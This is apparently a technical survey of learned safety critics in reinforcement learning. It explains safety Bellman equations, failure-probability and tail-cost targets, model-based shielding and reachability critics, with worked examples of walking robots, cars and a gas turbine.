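# Learned safety critics: predicting future constraint violation in reinforcement learning

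## What a safety critic is and where it acts

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system by trying actions and observing what follows. When the system is physical, this can cause damage. A legged robot that tries a bad gait can fall over, and a car that turns too late can hit a barrier. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely or how severe a later failure is, given the present situation and a possible action. A failure means entering a state that the designer has labelled unacceptable, such as a fall or a collision, and much of the literature calls it a constraint violation. A control program can use the estimate to reject dangerous actions or replace them with milder ones, often while the agent is still learning its task.

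### A robot that must walk without falling

Suppose a four-legged robot has to walk forward quickly. Its state $s$ describes its joint angles, body tilt and speed at one moment. An action $a$ is a command to the motors. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually with some randomness. The reward $r$ is a number the robot's program receives after each time step, here the distance covered. If the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

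Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, set out the standard quantities. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

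$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Learning algorithms exploit this equation directly. After each observed step they move their estimate of the left side a little towards the right side, and over many steps the effect of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

The same machinery can estimate danger. Let the failure label $c(s)$ be 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise, and let a fall end the episode (one attempt from start to finish). Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a state as the probability that the robot, following its policy, ever reaches a failure from there. They then show that this probability is itself a return. Charge a cost of 1 once when an episode ends in failure and 0 at every other step, and the undiscounted sum of costs is 1 for an episode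 with a fall and 0 for one without; its expectation is the probability of falling. So risk has a Bellman equation too:

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_C^\pi(s',a')\,\right].$$

A robot that has already fallen has a score of 1. A standing robot's score is the average of the possible scores one step later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a long stride ends in a firm stance with probability 0.8, where the score is 0.05, and in a stumble with probability 0.2, where the score is 0.6. The stride's score is then $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.16$. A critic that learns from such an equation is called a safety Q-function. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) use this form with a safety discount, a factor that gives less weight to failures further in the future.

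A designer can subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot falls, but a separate estimate of risk also provides a number to compare with a limit. This estimate remains usable when the task's reward changes, because what counts as a fall stays the same. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield. Including a penalty for explosions in the yield seems inappropriate when lives are at stake, and the operator still does not learn how probable an explosion is. However, they also show that if reward and risk share one discount factor, maximising a weighted difference of value and risk leads to exactly the same policies as a suitable penalty for failure.

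### Putting a limit on failure

A constrained Markov decision process adds such a limit to the problem. In the version that Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, adopt, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; V_R^\pi(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(\mu) \le \chi.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $V_R$ is the expected return, $V_C$ is the expected probability of failure in an episode, and $\chi$ is the failure rate the designer accepts. With $\chi = 0.05$, the robot is allowed to fall in one episode out of twenty.

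Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still be dangerous from some starting states. Suppose a robot starts on a dry floor 90% of the time, with a risk of 0.01, and on ice 10% of the time, with a risk of 0.41. Its average risk is 0.05, which satisfies the constraint. Geibel and Wysotzki require the risk to stay below the limit from every state in a set that the designer chooses, which would rule out this policy if the set included the icy start. Some systems need an even stricter constraint. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) discuss machines such as datacenter cooling units, where operators can never allow a violation of critical constraints. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a limit of zero on the undiscounted risk turns their problem into robust optimal control, but such strict constraints may be hard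 to meet when the system's dynamics are unknown, so they limit the probability of a violation instead.

### Why a label for the present state is too late

A classifier that recognises fallen robots from their joint angles is easy to train but nearly useless as a safeguard, because it raises the alarm only once the robot is on the floor. Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car that hasn't reached a wall may already be unable to stop in time, so its failure label is still 0 even though nothing the driver does can keep it there. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß et al., 2008) calls a state supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a damaging event will never occur.

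In their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, such a state can look good because its reward is high. The controller raises or lowers the fuel setting by 0.05 per step. High fuel brings high reward but also increases a vibration in the combustion chamber. Each step multiplies the vibration by twice the new fuel setting, so it grows when the setting is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below. A reward below −1 counts as damage. If the controller starts at fuel 0.5 and vibration 0.1 and raises the fuel at every step, the vibration is about 0.98 when the fuel reaches 0.85. The controller can still avoid damage by cutting fuel steadily from there, and the vibration peaks near 5.7. One more increase brings the fuel to 0.9, the vibration to 1.76 and the reward to about 3.1, the highest so far, but damage is now unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the vibration rises to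 3.0, 4.8, 7.2 and then 10.1, and the reward falls to about −2 on the fourth step.

The action to forbid was the last increase in fuel, four steps before any label changed. A safety critic therefore has to score actions by what follows them. Srinivasan and colleagues note that supervised learning would be enough to predict the label at a single time step, but that predicting the probability of failure over all later steps calls for the Bellman equation. The equation carries the label back from the failure to the decisions before it.

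### What happens at each time step

The critic does its work between the policy and the motors, in a loop that runs once per time step:

1. The task policy, which aims at reward, reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The safety critic computes a risk score for that state and action.
3. The safety filter compares the score with a threshold. At or below the threshold it passes the action on; above it, the filter vetoes the action and supplies another.
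4. The robot executes the action, and the environment returns a new state, a reward and a failure label.
5. The program stores the whole step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which the policy and the critic both learn.

With a threshold of 0.10, the filter would veto the long stride that scored 0.16 and let through a shorter one that scored 0.04. Designs differ mainly in where the replacement comes from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw new actions from the same policy until one passes. If none does, they execute the least risky action they have drawn, as do Srinivasan and colleagues. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead hand control to a second policy trained to lower the risk score. In the turbine at fuel 0.9, every available action would exceed the threshold, so the filter has to intervene before the system reaches that state.

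After a veto, the stored step can include the proposed action, the executed action, or both. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists training on the proposed action among the common faults of safe learning systems, because the critic then attaches the outcome to an action that never happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues nonetheless train their task policy on its own proposals, because otherwise it would never connect a vetoed proposal with its result and might go on making it. This treats the filter as part of the task policy's environment, where proposing a lunge can result in the robot stepping back. Storing both actions makes it possible to follow both recommendations, with the safety critic trained on the executed action and a task policy of this kind trained on the proposed one.

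Much of the data in the buffer is off-policy, meaning that a different policy collected it. It may come from an earlier version of the robot's own policy, a human operator or another task. A safety Q-function can learn from such data because its Bellman equation needs only single steps. Given a recorded state, action and next state, the program can use the current policy to choose the next action and then score that action. If it takes the next action from the record instead, the estimate partly reflects the behavior of the policy that collected the data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from a reckless early policy can make even a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it.

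The buffer records outcomes only for executed actions, so when the filter wrongly vetoes an action, the buffer gains no evidence that the action was harmless.

### During learning and after it

A safety critic can be used during training or after it, and the demands on it differ. During training, the policy keeps changing and the critic is still learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues criticize several earlier methods for producing a safe policy only once training has converged, which leaves a robot at risk of damage before then. But they also concede that an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns about danger only from a failure label must fail a few times. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by having their agent first learn what a fall is where falls do little damage, such as in simulation or at low speed. The agent then uses the critic on a task where falls do more damage.

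After training, the designer may freeze the policy and keep the filter running as a safeguard. The critic then no longer learns from new failures unless someone retrains it, and conditions may drift away from its training data. Bista therefore advises against relying only on constraints applied during training, and recommends adding monitoring and a conservative fallback policy at run time.

Whether the filter can safely be removed depends on how the policy learned. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns only to maximize reward, so the robot's safety depends on the task policy, critic and recovery policy together. Srinivasan and colleagues and Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the risk score to update the policy, which pushes it towards actions the filter would allow unchanged. Bista's intervention rate, the frequency with which the filter changes the policy's action, helps show how much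 the policy relies on the filter. Two robots may fall equally rarely even if the filter intervenes in 1% of steps for one and 40% for the other, but the second robot's filter should stay on.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were estimating risk before they used the estimates to veto actions. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) used two Q-functions, one for reward and one for the probability of reaching an error state. Their algorithm starts with the lowest-risk policy and increases the weight on reward until the risk in some state exceeds a limit. On a 36-cell grid with a risk limit of 0.13, the policy that ignored risk exceeded the limit in two cells where the safest policy stayed within it. The algorithm found a compromise policy that stayed within the limit in both cells. They also applied the method to controlling a simulated feed tank for a distillation column. The risk estimate affects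 which policy is chosen, but no separate component checks individual actions.

Hans and colleagues added that check in 2008. Their safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action if a backup policy then took over, and the agent explores only actions that the function rates as safe. The agent explored the turbine simulation without causing damage, with either a handwritten backup policy or one learned from 324 recorded steps. With the learned policy, however, it treated actions as unsafe too early and explored less. The turbine has only two state variables and no randomness. The paper leaves larger and noisier systems, as well as errors in the safety function itself, as open problems.

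*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) brought the check to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policies and Q-functions. It trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting position and allows an action only if that policy's Q-value for it is high enough. When the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for anything else, this Q-value is the probability that a reset will succeed, and the risk score is one minus the Q-value. In a small grid world, raising the required Q-value from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time to solve the task. The criterion is stricter than safety requires, because a robot can be safe in a place from which it cannot easily return to the start. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that requiring a full reset can be impractical or inefficient.

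In October 2020, three papers trained critics to predict failure directly, without the reset. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic on one task and transferred it to a riskier one. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic on recorded failures before the agent took its first step, and paired it with the recovery policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the training objective so that the critic would tend to overestimate risk.

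## Choosing what the critic should predict

The three critics of October 2020 all estimate a probability of failure, but to define a training target, the designer must also decide how far ahead to look, whether some failures count more than others, and how the robot will behave after the action being evaluated. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 will let through quite different actions depending on these choices.

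Consider a robot that falls with probability 0.02 on every fast step, regardless of earlier steps. An attempt lasts 100 steps unless the robot falls sooner. The table lists five possible targets and the score for fast walking under each.

| Target | Labels needed | Meaning of the number | Fast walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at the next step | 0 or 1 for the next state | Probability that this action leads straight to failure | 0.02 |
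| Discounted eventual failure | 0 or 1 for every state | Probability of failure, with later failures counting less | 0.66 at a discount of 0.99 |
| Failure within a fixed horizon | 0 or 1 for every state | Probability of failure in that many steps | 0.45 for 30 steps |
| Expected cumulative cost | A cost for every step | Average total cost from here on | 0.87 if a fall costs 1 |
| Tail of the cost distribution | A cost for every step | Average total cost in the worst cases | 1 for the worst 10% |

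Another option, the smallest safety margin on the path ahead, needs a signed distance to failure and has its own section below.

The next-step target, $P(c(s')=1 \mid s,a)$, is the easiest to learn. An ordinary classifier can estimate it from steps recorded under any policy, because the label depends only on the next state. This is enough for a slow robot arm that can stop within one step. For a car or a walking robot, a warning one step before the violation can be too late to prevent it.

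### The safety Bellman equation and its discount

To include later steps, let $T$ be the number of steps until the first failure, with $T=0$ if the robot has already failed and $T=\infty$ if it never does. Let $g$ be the safety discount. Since a failure ends the episode, at most one label in the episode equals 1, and the discounted sum of labels is simply $g^T$. The critic's target is the average of this quantity:

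$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} g^t c(s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g^T\right].$$

Each step before the failure contributes one factor of $g$, so the equation from the previous section changes in only one place:

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\, g\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_C^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

This is the safety Bellman equation. As Thananjeyan and colleagues point out, the score equals the probability of ever failing only when $g=1$. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, using a slowly updated copy of the critic to compute the right-hand side.

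The factor $1-c(s)$ is easy to leave out when adapting code written for rewards. Without it, a robot lying on the floor receives a label of 1 at every step unless the episode ends. At a discount of 0.99, its score climbs towards $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The score then measures time spent on the floor, so a threshold between 0 and 1 no longer makes sense.

For the fast-walking robot the equation has a simple solution. After each step the robot has either fallen, with probability $p$, or is back in the same situation, so $Q = g\,(p + (1-p)\,Q)$ and

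$$Q = \frac{gp}{1-g(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a robot that is walking fast has a probability $p=0.02$ of falling at each step. A critic that predicts the discounted probability of a fall, $\gamma p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, outputs 0.66, 0.15 and 0.07 for discount factors $\gamma$ of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8. The robot's true chance of falling within 100 steps is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, in all three cases. With a veto threshold of 0.1, fast walking is blocked at the two higher discount factors and allowed at 0.8.

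A discounted score can be read as the probability that the robot falls before the danger ends, if the danger has probability $1-g$ of ending for good after each step. On average the danger lasts about 100 steps at a discount of 0.99, 10 steps at 0.9 and 5 steps at 0.8. A controller that makes 50 decisions per second takes 100 steps in two seconds, while one that makes five per second takes 20 seconds. Changing the control frequency without adjusting the discount therefore changes what the critic predicts.

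A low discount also gives low scores to failures that are certain but distant. An unavoidable fall $k$ steps away scores $g^k$. With a discount of 0.8, a certain fall eleven steps away scores 0.086, which is below a threshold of 0.1. By the time the score exceeds the threshold, the fall can no longer be prevented. The discount should therefore be high enough for the score to cross the threshold while the robot can still recover.

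Setting $g=1$ causes other problems. A robot that runs indefinitely with any constant risk of falling will eventually fall, so a careful gait with one fall in 100,000 steps scores 1, the same as a reckless one. For a robot that can stand still safely forever, the equation reduces to $Q=Q$, which every number satisfies, so training need not converge to zero, the correct value. An undiscounted critic therefore makes sense mainly for tasks whose episodes reliably end. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the discount below 1 to limit how far the failure signal spreads to earlier steps.

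### Failure within a fixed horizon

A designer can instead ask for the probability $Q_n$ of a failure within the next $n$ steps and give all of those steps full weight. The recursion is similar, but it counts down:

$$Q_n^\pi(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{n-1}^\pi(s',a')\right], \qquad Q_0^\pi(s,a) = c(s).$$

A network that learns this way needs the number of remaining steps as an input, or a separate output for each number. A simpler method labels each recorded step 1 if a failure followed within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise, then trains a classifier on those labels. The classifier predicts failures under the policy that made the recording, which may no longer be in use. A 2026 study of a quadruped uses labels of this kind (see the section on learned control barrier functions).

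This target has the advantage that people can check the critic's predictions directly. If 1,000 recorded steps each got a score of 0.1 for a 30-step horizon, a fall should have followed within 30 steps in about 100 of them. A discounted score has no comparably direct check. The disadvantage of the fixed horizon is its abrupt cutoff, since a failure at step 30 counts in full but one at step 31 doesn't count. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with a robot between two vats of acid. Looking two squares ahead, the robot can avoid the nearer vat, but it can't tell that the conveyor belt beside it leads unavoidably into the other one.

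### Average cost and its tail

Some violations don't end the episode. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, incurring a cost for each step in violation. The usual target is the expected sum of these costs. Its Bellman equation has no termination factor, and the costs can be graded by severity. If each step in violation costs 1, an undiscounted expected sum of 25 means 25 such steps on average. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) gives the target's mathematical advantage, that the ordinary Bellman operator applies to it unchanged, and its weakness, that it covers only the average case.

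If 95% of a policy's episodes have zero cost and 5% have a cost of 500, its average cost is $0.05\times 500 = 25$. The policy meets a limit of 25, although one episode in twenty has a cost twenty times the limit. A policy can also meet the limit on average but exceed it often by a small amount. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step task in which each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, with a limit of 1.95. If a policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected total cost is at most 1.9, whatever its first action. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, which brings the total cost to 2 and exceeds the limit.

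Their remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of outcomes stay at or below, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the CVaR is the ordinary average. In the example with costs of 0 and 500, half of the worst 10% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 250, ten times the limit.

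This number can't be computed from the average cost alone, so the critic has to represent the distribution of costs. The 2021 algorithm learns a mean $Q_C$ and a variance $V_C$, each with its own Bellman equation, and treats the distribution as normal. The CVaR is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, $Q_C + \alpha^{-1}\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))\sqrt{V_C}$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For $\alpha=0.1$ the multiple is about 1.75. In the example the standard deviation is 109, so the formula gives about 216 instead of the true value of 250. At $\alpha=0.05$ it gives 250 instead of 500, because a normal distribution represents rare, very high-cost episodes badly.

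Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore tried a more flexible critic. Their network takes a fraction $u$ as an extra input and outputs the matching cost $F_C^{-1}(u)$. Averaging its outputs for random fractions between $1-\alpha$ and 1 gives the CVaR. They tested both critics on a toy game about spies, who choose how much risk to take on each mission. In one version many spies retire early, so total costs form two clusters. With a limit of 15 on the average of the worst 10%, the policy trained with the bell-curve critic broke the limit, while the one trained with the flexible critic kept to it. Both policies kept to the limit in a version with a single cluster. The flexible critic was also inexact, and its policies strayed further from the limit as $\alpha$ became smaller.

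It is less clear whether a better tail estimate leads to better behavior. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But most of these policies also had a mean cost above the limit, so they failed even the easier goal of meeting it on average. The exception was constrained policy optimization (CPO) on one task, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-10% average of 139. However, it made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9 where other algorithms reached 25.

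Tetteh and Fleming then trained critics with 32 quantiles on the tasks with dense hazards. Penalizing the predicted tail more strongly pushed the return towards zero but still left the worst-10% average above about 130. On two easier simulated locomotion tasks, they found policies with a safe tail and a good return, but an ordinary average-cost method with a stricter internal limit worked as well. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This seems plausible, though they say that the navigation result does not isolate a cause.

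How researchers measure success also matters. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) combine a quantile critic with a penalty weight that follows the CVaR of recent episodes, and report the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the tables behind that result give mean costs, which can't show whether the tail improved. The critic's own CVaR can't show this either, because it describes discounted costs from one state and action onwards, whereas a limit on episodes applies to undiscounted totals.

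If a robot's fall ends the episode, the total cost is 0 or 1. The average cost over the worst 10% of episodes is then ten times the probability of falling, capped at 1, so the designer can predict that probability and skip the tail critic. A tail critic can add information only where costs accumulate or differ in severity.

### Whose future the score describes

Every target that covers more than the next step depends on what the robot does afterwards. In the Bellman equation, this behavior enters through the next action $a'$, which can come from the task policy alone, the task policy with its filter, or the safest possible policy.

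Suppose the walking robot can also take slow steps, on which it never falls, but its task policy always walks fast. A critic that evaluates this policy with a discount of 0.99 scores a fast step at 0.664 and a slow step at 0.658, because the slow step only delays the fast walking by one step. These scores are accurate but almost useless for choosing between the two actions, since nearly all the risk comes from later fast walking that the filter would prevent.

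Data from the reckless early policies that the previous section warned about inflates the score for the same reason. For example, a careful step may occur many times in the replay buffer. In half of the recordings, a random early policy took over afterwards and fell 80% of the time; in the other half, the current policy continued with its filter and fell 4% of the time. A critic that learns from the recorded next actions will score the step near 0.42, although the current risk is 0.04. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which the critic needs examples of dangerous behavior to learn what danger is but also needs examples of what the filtered policy does next. During pretraining, their program trains the task policy on a buffer of all its unfiltered experience and the critic on a separate buffer of fresh episodes from the filtered policy.

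Thananjeyan and colleagues also evaluate the combination of policies that will run, in their case the task policy plus the recovery policy. They draw the next action in the Bellman equation from that combination, so the critic can still learn from older steps. This is the natural choice for a filter in operation, because the critic's scores describe the system that the designer is about to switch on. The scores hold only for that system, so the critic needs retraining if someone changes the threshold or the fallback action.

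This choice is also circular, as the walking robot shows. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. If the filter always passes fast steps, a fast step scores 0.66 and the filter should veto it. If the filter always replaces fast steps with slow ones, a single fast step followed by slow walking scores only $0.99\times 0.02$, or about 0.02, and the filter should pass it. Neither rule is consistent with the scores it produces, so the critic's scores and the filter's decisions can oscillate during training.

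Evaluating the safest possible policy removes the circularity. The equation takes the best next action instead of the policy's own:

$$Q_C^*(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\, g\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a'} Q_C^*(s',a')\right].$$

This score indicates whether the robot could still avoid failure. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar critic, but it predicts the worst future safety margin instead of a failure label. A program can't try every next action when motor commands are continuous, so *FAITH* trains a second network, the backup actor, to supply the action with the lowest predicted harm. The Bellman target uses this action instead of the recorded next action, so old data from reckless behavior distorts the critic's predictions less. *FAITH* also keeps old unsafe steps in a large buffer so that the critic stays accurate in dangerous regions as the task policy learns to avoid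 them. Because the target doesn't depend on the task policy, the critic is a good candidate for reuse in a new task with the same robot and the same definition of failure.

The score assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the step being scored. A filter that responds to a veto by drawing another action from the task policy may not make the robot do so, and the score then underestimates the danger. Randomness adds to the problem. For the walking robot, $Q_C^*$ gives each fast step a score of about 0.02, because the robot could always walk slowly from then on. The filter passes every fast step, and the robot has an 87% chance of falling within 100 steps. This buildup of risk can't happen with a perfect critic under the deterministic dynamics that Zhang and colleagues assume, because each step either leaves a safe path available or doesn't. The section on thresholds covers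 how risk accumulates over repeated checks.

### A learned score or simulated futures

A designer who has a model of the dynamics can estimate the probability of failure within $n$ steps more directly, by simulating many futures and counting the failures. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, approximate model-based shielding, does this with a model that the agent learns during training. They add a prediction of safety costs to DreamerV3, a neural network that compresses game images into a short description of the situation and predicts how it will develop.

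For every proposed action, the program runs 512 simulations in the model, each of which takes the action and then follows the task policy for 15 steps. The designer accepts a failure probability of 0.1 and subtracts 0.09 for estimation error, so at most 1% of the simulations, or five of the 512, may contain a violation. If more do, a backup policy that has learned to minimize costs chooses the action instead. The simulations follow the task policy without its filter, so the check is as conservative as a critic for the current policy.

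Goodall and Belardinelli also work out how many simulations such a check needs. If the model were perfect, then to keep the estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, it would be enough to simulate

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. With 512 futures and $\epsilon=0.09$, $\delta$ is about 0.0005. For a learned model their bound requires four times as many futures, and for the same 512 it gives a $\delta$ of only about 0.25. It also requires that in every state the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon/n$ for any event. Over 30 steps that is 0.003, which is a lot to ask of a network that predicts video games. They call the assumption quite strong themselves and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

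Model errors also accumulate over a long simulation, so the program stops after 15 steps and adds a safety critic's estimate of the costs that follow, which extends the check to 30 steps. The accuracy of this extension depends on the critic, and the sampling bounds don't cover it. Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because they worry more about needless vetoes than about missed dangers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead biased their critic toward overestimates.

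In five Atari games with safety labels, the agent with this filter committed fewer violations during training than the same agent without it. The count fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in a martial arts game, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in a racing game. Two agents with neither a dynamics model nor a filter did at least as well in the racing game, with 129,012 and 108,000 violations. Each figure comes from a single training run, and none of the other agents filtered its actions with a critic alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the simulations added.

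A critic needs one pass through a network per action, whereas simulating 512 futures of 15 steps takes 7,680 model predictions. But the simulation adapts immediately when the task policy changes, while a critic needs further training to learn the new policy's risk. A designer can also shorten the simulation's horizon without retraining. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes the same trade-off for a shield that plans ahead in grid worlds, where a longer horizon avoids short-sighted choices but takes more computing. The shield gives hard guarantees, but the designer must supply a conservative safety model and a fallback controller, which are usually missing when someone turns to a learned critic.

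Rare failures are difficult for both methods. If an action leads to disaster in one of every 1,000 futures, a batch of 512 simulations will contain no disasters about 60% of the time, even with a perfect model. A critic can pool evidence from many similar states and may detect a risk that small, but only if its training data contains some of the failures.

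## Training a critic on the worst future margin

A failure label is 0 on almost every step, so a critic learns little from it until a failure occurs. A safety margin $m(s)$ is informative at every step because it measures the signed distance from failure, which is positive in a safe state and negative after a failure. For a car approaching a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall in meters. A recording in which the car stops 20 cm short is then useful training data, even though all its failure labels are 0.

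As a warning, the present margin alone comes as late as the present label. A reachability critic therefore predicts the smallest margin on the best available future path:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \; \min_{t\ge 0}\; m(s_t).$$

The safe set contains the states where this value is zero or more, which are exactly the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Control engineers call the exact computation of this function Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time.

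Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and can brake at 2 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ meters to stop. At 5 m/s that is 6.25 m, so the value is $10-6.25=3.75$ m. At 7 m/s it is 12.25 m, so the value is −2.25 m, although the present margin is 10 m in both cases. The negative value assumes a simulator in which the car can pass through the wall. A real car would hit the wall at 3 m/s and stop there, so a designer working with real crashes needs another measure of severity, such as the speed at impact.

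To judge a proposed action, the critic estimates $Q_m(s,a)$, the smallest margin if the car takes action $a$ first and acts as safely as possible afterwards. At 5 m/s, coasting for half a second uses 2.5 m and leaves a value of 1.25 m, while coasting for a full second leaves −1.25 m. Unlike a risk score, the margin has a natural threshold at zero. A filter with that threshold allows the half-second coast and vetoes the full-second one.

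### From a grid to a learned critic

For deterministic dynamics, the worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. *Cross-embodiment* work on safety filters, which aims at filters that several robot bodies can share, starts from the same equation, as in *CrossSafe* (2026):

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{m(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The classical method is to solve the equation on a grid. A program divides the state space into cells, sets $V=m$ in each, and applies the equation repeatedly. In the first pass, $V$ becomes negative in cells from which every action leads to the wall. In the next pass, it becomes negative in the cells one step further back, and the negative region grows until the values stop changing. With 100 points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness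 Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, far too few for a walking robot.

A neural network trained on sampled steps doesn't need a grid, but its outputs start at arbitrary values, and the equation may not correct them. For a car parked 10 m from the wall, the equation is $V=\min\{10,V\}$, which every number up to 10 satisfies. The grid computation stays at 10 because it starts there. If a network's estimate for the parked car drops to −3 during training, nothing in the equation raises it again.

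Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle with a discount. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = (1-g)\,m(s) + g\,\min\Big\{m(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car it becomes $V=(1-g)\cdot 10+g\min\{10,V\}$, and the only solution is 10.

The same thing happens in general because the discounted update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Take two estimates that differ by at most $D$ in every state. Choosing the best next action cannot increase the largest difference, and neither can taking the smaller of the result and the same present margin. Multiplication by $g$ then reduces it to at most $gD$. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to one solution from any starting point. In Q-learning, the program computes the target for each recorded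 step,

$$y = (1-g)\,m(s) + g\,\min\Big\{m(s),\; \max_{a'} Q_m(s',a')\Big\},$$

and moves its estimate of $Q_m(s,a)$ towards $y$. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions and went on to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### What the discount costs

*λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid safety, interprets $g$ as the probability that the episode continues, as Hsu and colleagues do. With probability $1-g$, the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. A robot that is certain to fail therefore gets some credit for each step before it fails.

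This credit can be large enough to hide the failure. If the worst margin $m_{\text{fail}}$ lies $n$ steps ahead, and the margins before it have a discounted average of $\bar m$, a robot whose margin shrinks steadily has the value

$$V = (1-g^n)\,\bar m + g^n\, m_{\text{fail}}.$$

If a failure of −2.25 m lies 20 steps ahead and the margins on the way average 5 m, the estimate at a discount of 0.99 is about −0.9, which is too mild but has the right sign. At 0.9 it is about +4.1, so a filter with a threshold of zero would treat the state as comfortably safe even though it leads to failure. The sign changes at a discount of about 0.98. The car at 7 m/s has smaller margins on its way to the wall, but the sign of its estimate also depends on the discount. If its braking is divided into 20 steps of 0.175 seconds, the estimate is −1.4 at 0.99 and +3.6 at 0.9.

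The error always goes in this direction because the discounted equation mixes the undiscounted right-hand side with $m(s)$, which is never smaller, so the discounted value is never below the true one. A perfectly trained critic would therefore never reject a safe state but could accept doomed ones, whereas a safety filter should err towards rejecting safe states.

Raising $g$ towards 1 brings the discounted solution closer to the true value, but starting with $g$ close to 1 makes learning slow. Shrinking an initial error a hundredfold takes 44 exact updates of all states at $g = 0.9$, about 460 at 0.99 and about 46,000 at 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that starting at 0.99 made training converge extremely slowly and gave poor values. One of their schedules starts at 0.8 and halves the gap between $g$ and 1 after every 5% of training, up to a limit of 0.999999.

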